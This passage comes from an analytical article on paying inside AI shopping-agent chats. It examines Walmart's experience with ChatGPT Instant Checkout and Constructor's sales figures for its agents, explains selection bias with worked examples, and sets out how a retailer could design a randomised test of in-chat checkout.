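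The comparison may make paying in the chat look less effective than it is. According to Modern Retail, Walmart was comparing two selections of products, so the ones sold in the chat may have been harder to sell. People who click through to a shop have also already shown some interest. Suppose ChatGPT shows a lamp to 1,000 people, 300 click through to Walmart and 9 buy it. The conversion rate among those who clicked is 3%. If ChatGPT shows the lamp to another 1,000 people who can pay in the chat, and 10 buy it, the rate is 1%, or three times lower, even though the chat sold one more lamp. Danker did not specify in published remarks which shoppers Walmart counted.

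However, Walmart could see its total sales, and Danker called them disappointing. The company then replaced Instant Checkout with Sparky and its own checkout. Instant Checkout clearly did badly, but the factor of three is a poor estimate of the effect of moving payment into a chat on a retailer's own site.

### Would an on-site agent have the same problems?

Danker blamed the way Instant Checkout sold items one at a time. Customers feared they would "receive five boxes when they actually just want it all in one", and some already had other things in their Walmart cart. Agentic Checkout could have the same problem, because Constructor hasn't confirmed that the agent uses the retailer's ordinary cart. If it doesn't, a shopper who has socks in the cart and pays for a jacket in the chat could end up with two orders and two delivery charges. The risk is greater in the AI Shopping Agent because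 people who ask it about a camping trip or a wedding outfit often need several items.

By some accounts, OpenAI also still had no system for collecting and remitting sales tax in February 2026. That is a good reason for merchants to stay away, but it hardly explains why shoppers didn't buy, since few of them think about who remits the tax. It also matters much less on a retailer's own site, where the retailer has long handled sales tax.

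Instant Checkout also lacked much of what a shopper's account with a retailer provides. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature needed live stock figures, coupons, promotions, customer data, a link to the loyalty scheme and store pick-up. Instant Checkout never got all of these. A retailer with an on-site agent has an advantage because its systems already include them, but it still has to connect them to the chat. Shoppers who can't use a discount code or collect points there will have a good reason to go back to the ordinary checkout.

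Trust should be less of a problem, because someone using a retailer's on-site agent is already dealing with the brand. An Expedia executive told Modern Retail that its customers want to book with a brand they trust, not within an AI platform. Still, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions on their behalf. Agentic Checkout appears to require less trust, because the shopper presses the button to pay. The share of people willing to pay this way is probably higher than 23%, though some will dislike seeing a card form in a chat window.

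The best reason to expect a better result is that people on a retailer's site are closer to buying. Someone who asks ChatGPT about running shoes may be weeks away from a purchase, while someone on a shoe's product page who asks whether it runs small may need only that answer before buying. This applies more to the Product Insights Agent than to the AI Shopping Agent, which people may well use for early research too.

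Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, objected to Instant Checkout from the retailers' side. He told Modern Retail that a retailer doesn't want people to "just go and buy" one item, because it wants to show them its other products. An ordinary cart page is a good place to suggest a belt to go with the trousers. A shopper who pays as soon as the trousers look right may never see the belt, so faster payment could mean more orders but smaller ones. The agent could suggest the belt before showing the pay button, but that would add a step.

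Retailers and AI companies are still pursuing in-chat payment. In the month that OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, Gap said it was letting customers buy its products directly in Gemini, and Sephora was planning a checkout inside its ChatGPT app (Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*). OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026 with Wallet, which lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets, as Wahba reports. A later version might fix the problems that made Instant Checkout fail.

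### Constructor's sales figures

Constructor's *Turn Shopper Intent Into Revenue With AI Agents Built for Conversational Commerce* credits the AI Shopping Agent with 16% more revenue per visitor, a 12% higher conversion rate and 5% larger orders. Constructor published these numbers in 2025, before Agentic Checkout existed, so they come from an agent that sent shoppers to the ordinary checkout.

"Revenue per visitor" suggests that Constructor compared all visitors to a site, including those who ignored the agent. If Constructor showed the agent to a random half of them, the result would be good evidence that the agent raises sales. Constructor doesn't say whether it did this, which retailers took part or how long the comparison lasted.

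The three numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Revenue per visitor is the conversion rate per visitor multiplied by the average order, so a 12% rise in one and a 5% rise in the other would give 17.6%, not 16%. Rounding can't fully explain the gap. Most likely, the figures come from different retailers or periods, or the conversion rate is per visit rather than per visitor. The gap is a reason not to treat the three as results of a single experiment.

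Constructor reports far larger increases for its Product Insights Agent: a 197% higher purchase rate, 178% more revenue and 210% more additions to the cart. The first figure means that users bought almost three times as often. But it is "compared to non-users", which is a much weaker comparison because shoppers choose whether to ask the agent a question.

The case of the lighting retailer Lightopia has the same weakness. Constructor (2025) reported that Lightopia's shoppers who used the Product Insights Agent added items to the cart at a 52% higher rate and made purchases at a 56% higher rate than those who didn't. Here, at least, the retailer is named. Its chief merchandising officer called the impact "clear and meaningful", but also said that only "a small slice" of traffic had used the agent so far.

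### When keen buyers ask more questions

A comparison between users and non-users can show a large increase in sales even if the agent has no effect. Suppose 10,000 people look at a lamp, and the agent's answers change nobody's mind. 1,000 of them are keen, and 20% of those will buy it. The other 9,000 are browsing, and 2% of those will. Keen shoppers are more likely to ask the agent whether the lamp takes a dimmable bulb, because they are thinking about where to put it, so a larger share of the agent's users will buy.

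| | Keen shoppers | Browsers | Total | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the agent | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 80 + 12 = 92 | 9.2% |
| Didn't ask | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 | 120 + 168 = 288 | 3.2% |

The people who asked bought at a rate 188% higher than those who didn't, close to Constructor's figure of 197%. If the retailer removed the agent, it would still sell exactly 380 lamps.

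Constructor has found the same pattern in people who use a search box. In its study of 113 retail sites, covered in SalesTechStar's *Shoppers Who Search on Ecommerce Sites Drive Nearly Half of Online Revenue*, people who searched bought at 2.5 times the rate of those who didn't. Constructor described the searchers as having "high intent", meaning that many had come to buy something. The same is probably true of people who use a shopping agent's chat window. Walmart's report that Sparky users spend 35% more per order than the average customer may also reflect which shoppers choose to use Sparky, rather than its effect on their spending.

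Some people surely do buy a lamp because the agent told them it will work with their dimmer, but the effect on the whole shop is likely to be much smaller than the headline figure. If 5% of Lightopia's visitors used the agent and the agent itself raised their purchase rate by 56%, the shop's total purchases would go up by only 2.8%. Similarly, Wahba cites a report by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, or 2% of its business.

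### What the adoption figures count

Constructor's launch announcement relied on figures about how many people and companies use AI for shopping. According to Bacudo, Constructor cited research in which four in ten shoppers had used agentic shopping tools. The likely source is its own survey with Shopify, in which 38% of shoppers had tried such tools on retail sites, with Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky as the examples (Retail Today's *‘Help Me Plan a Tailgate’*). That share includes anyone who tried a tool only once. Among those who had used AI features on shopping sites, half said they were always or often helpful. This is encouraging for on-site agents, but it is little evidence of whether people want to pay inside one.

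According to Stripe, 80% of Link customers had used a chat-based agent in the past month, but that could include uses unrelated to shopping, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Only half of Link customers use AI for shopping research at least monthly, and research doesn't include paying. People who sign up for a digital wallet like Link are probably more comfortable with new technology than the average shopper, so a retailer shouldn't expect the same 80% among its own customers.

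The third figure is the 900% rise in the number of companies using Constructor's agents. This is a tenfold increase, but Constructor gave no starting number, so it could mean growth from 3 companies to 30 or from 30 to 300. The starting number was probably low, because Constructor was still introducing the Product Insights Agent to the public in November 2025, less than a year before it launched Agentic Checkout. Rapid growth from a low base is normal for a new product.

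### The 2026 holiday season

Data from outside Constructor show that shoppers who come from AI services buy more often and place larger orders than other shoppers. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of American consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Adobe, which measured clicks on links, found that visits to American retail sites from AI services on Cyber Monday were up 91% from the year before. Those visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, compared with 17% more likely a year earlier. They also brought in 103% more revenue per visit, which means the average order was about 18% larger.

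Salesforce, another large software company, measured a smaller increase in AI traffic of 67% (The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026)). The two companies track different shops and may define AI traffic differently. The growth also started from very little traffic. Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

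Selection bias is also a problem here. Shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026). They might have spent more even without AI. Some people who come from ChatGPT have also already decided what to buy.

The shoppers in Adobe's data chose products with help from a third-party AI service, then mostly paid through a retailer's ordinary checkout. Their high conversion rate is therefore evidence that AI helps people choose, or that people who use AI were already more likely to buy. It isn't evidence that paying in a chat increases sales. If anything, it shows that keen shoppers can get through an ordinary checkout.

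A closer look at these numbers does offer Constructor some support. Dividing the increase in purchases by the increase in additions to the cart gives a rough idea of what happened after shoppers had chosen something:

| Comparison | Adding to the cart | Buying | Implied purchases per cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Insights Agent users and non-users | 210% higher | 197% higher | 4% lower |
| The same comparison at Lightopia | 52% higher | 56% higher | 3% higher |
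| AI traffic and other traffic on Cyber Monday | 67% higher | 72% higher | 3% higher |

In all three comparisons, shoppers who used AI added items to the cart much more often, but after that they were about as likely to pay as everyone else. The ordinary checkout seems to lose the same share of both groups. Agentic Checkout is meant to reduce that loss, so it may well recover some sales. The calculation is crude, since Constructor and Adobe may count carts differently, and it can't separate people who disliked the extra pages from people who disliked the delivery charge.

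Few people let an AI agent pay for them. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days in 2025, so agents placed about $1 of every $2,000 in orders. Stripe's head of economic research responded that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it seemed to come back. The $20 million probably leaves out most purchases like those in Agentic Checkout, where the shopper places the order, but it suggests that many people who use AI to choose a present don't use it to pay.

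### A test that would settle it

A retailer could measure how Agentic Checkout affects sales by randomly splitting its agent's users into two groups. Both would get the same agent, with the same products, ranking and answers, but one group would pay in the conversation and the other would press a button that leads to the ordinary checkout. Random assignment would put about the same number of keen shoppers in each group, which removes the problem with the lamp.

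The retailer should count everyone in each group, including people who never reach the payment step. Comparing only the shoppers who paid in the chat with those who didn't would reintroduce the selection effect. The retailer should also count purchases anywhere on its site for a couple of weeks, because someone might choose a jacket in the chat on Monday and buy it on a laptop on Wednesday. Each person has to stay in the same group on every visit.

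If the chat offers Link and the ordinary checkout doesn't, a rise in sales might come from the saved card rather than the conversation. To rule this out, the retailer could add Link to the ordinary checkout for the test. It could also give a third group the ordinary checkout without Link, to find out how much of the gain it could get by adding Link alone.

The smaller the change in conversion rate a retailer wants to detect, the more people the test needs. A common rule of thumb is n = 16p(1 − p)/d², where n is the number of people in each group, p is the starting conversion rate and d is the change to be detected. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no change.

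For the agent at the start of this section, p is 0.06 and d is 0.006, the rise from 6.0% to 6.6%. The formula gives 16 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.006², or about 25,000 people per group and 50,000 altogether. If a million people visit the site each month and 2% of them use the agent, the test would take two and a half months. Detecting a rise half as large, from 6.0% to 6.3%, would take four times as many people and about ten months.

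The retailer could get a result sooner by waiting to assign people to groups until they press a button to buy, since both groups have the same experience up to that point. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 people who chose a product paid through the ordinary checkout, and 66 would pay in the chat. A rise from 60% to 66% is much easier to detect, so the formula gives only about 1,070 people per group. If one in ten agent users chooses a product, the test needs about 21,000 agent users in total, which this site would have in just over a month. But this version would miss any effect of shoppers using the agent more or less because they know they can pay in it.

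Sales alone aren't enough to judge the result. Suppose the ordinary checkout produces 60 orders per 1,000 agent users, with an average profit of $30 per order after returns. Suppose also that checkout in the chat produces 66 orders with an average profit of $27, because people buy fewer extras and return more items that don't fit. The chat's conversion rate would be 10% higher, but it would earn $1,782, compared with $1,800 for the ordinary checkout.

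Returns are a concern when people buy on an agent's advice. Wahba describes a test in which Visa had 22 personal AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the attempts led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Those were third-party agents, and Constructor's agent may do better with a retailer's own product data. Still, the retailer should wait until the return period ends, then subtract refunds, return postage, payment fees, disputed charges and Constructor's fee for the feature from its sales.

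A test needs more people to detect a change in profit than a change in conversion, because profit also varies from order to order. If the $30 average profit in the ordinary checkout had a standard deviation of $40 among buyers, detecting a 10% rise in profit per agent user would take more than 70,000 people in each group. Few retailers have enough agent users for that. A large retailer could use the conversion rate as an early sign and keep the test running until it had enough orders to compare profits.

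Constructor is well placed to run such a test. It publishes a blog about its experiments, *Split/Test Digest*, and offers retailers a free trial of two to four weeks to prove that its software pays for itself. For most retailers, four weeks would be too short to detect a 10% rise among all agent users. With 10,000 people in each group, the smallest rise a test could reliably detect would be from 6% to about 7%. But Constructor could run the same test at several retailers and combine the results, comparing the two groups within each shop so that differences between shops don't distort the total.
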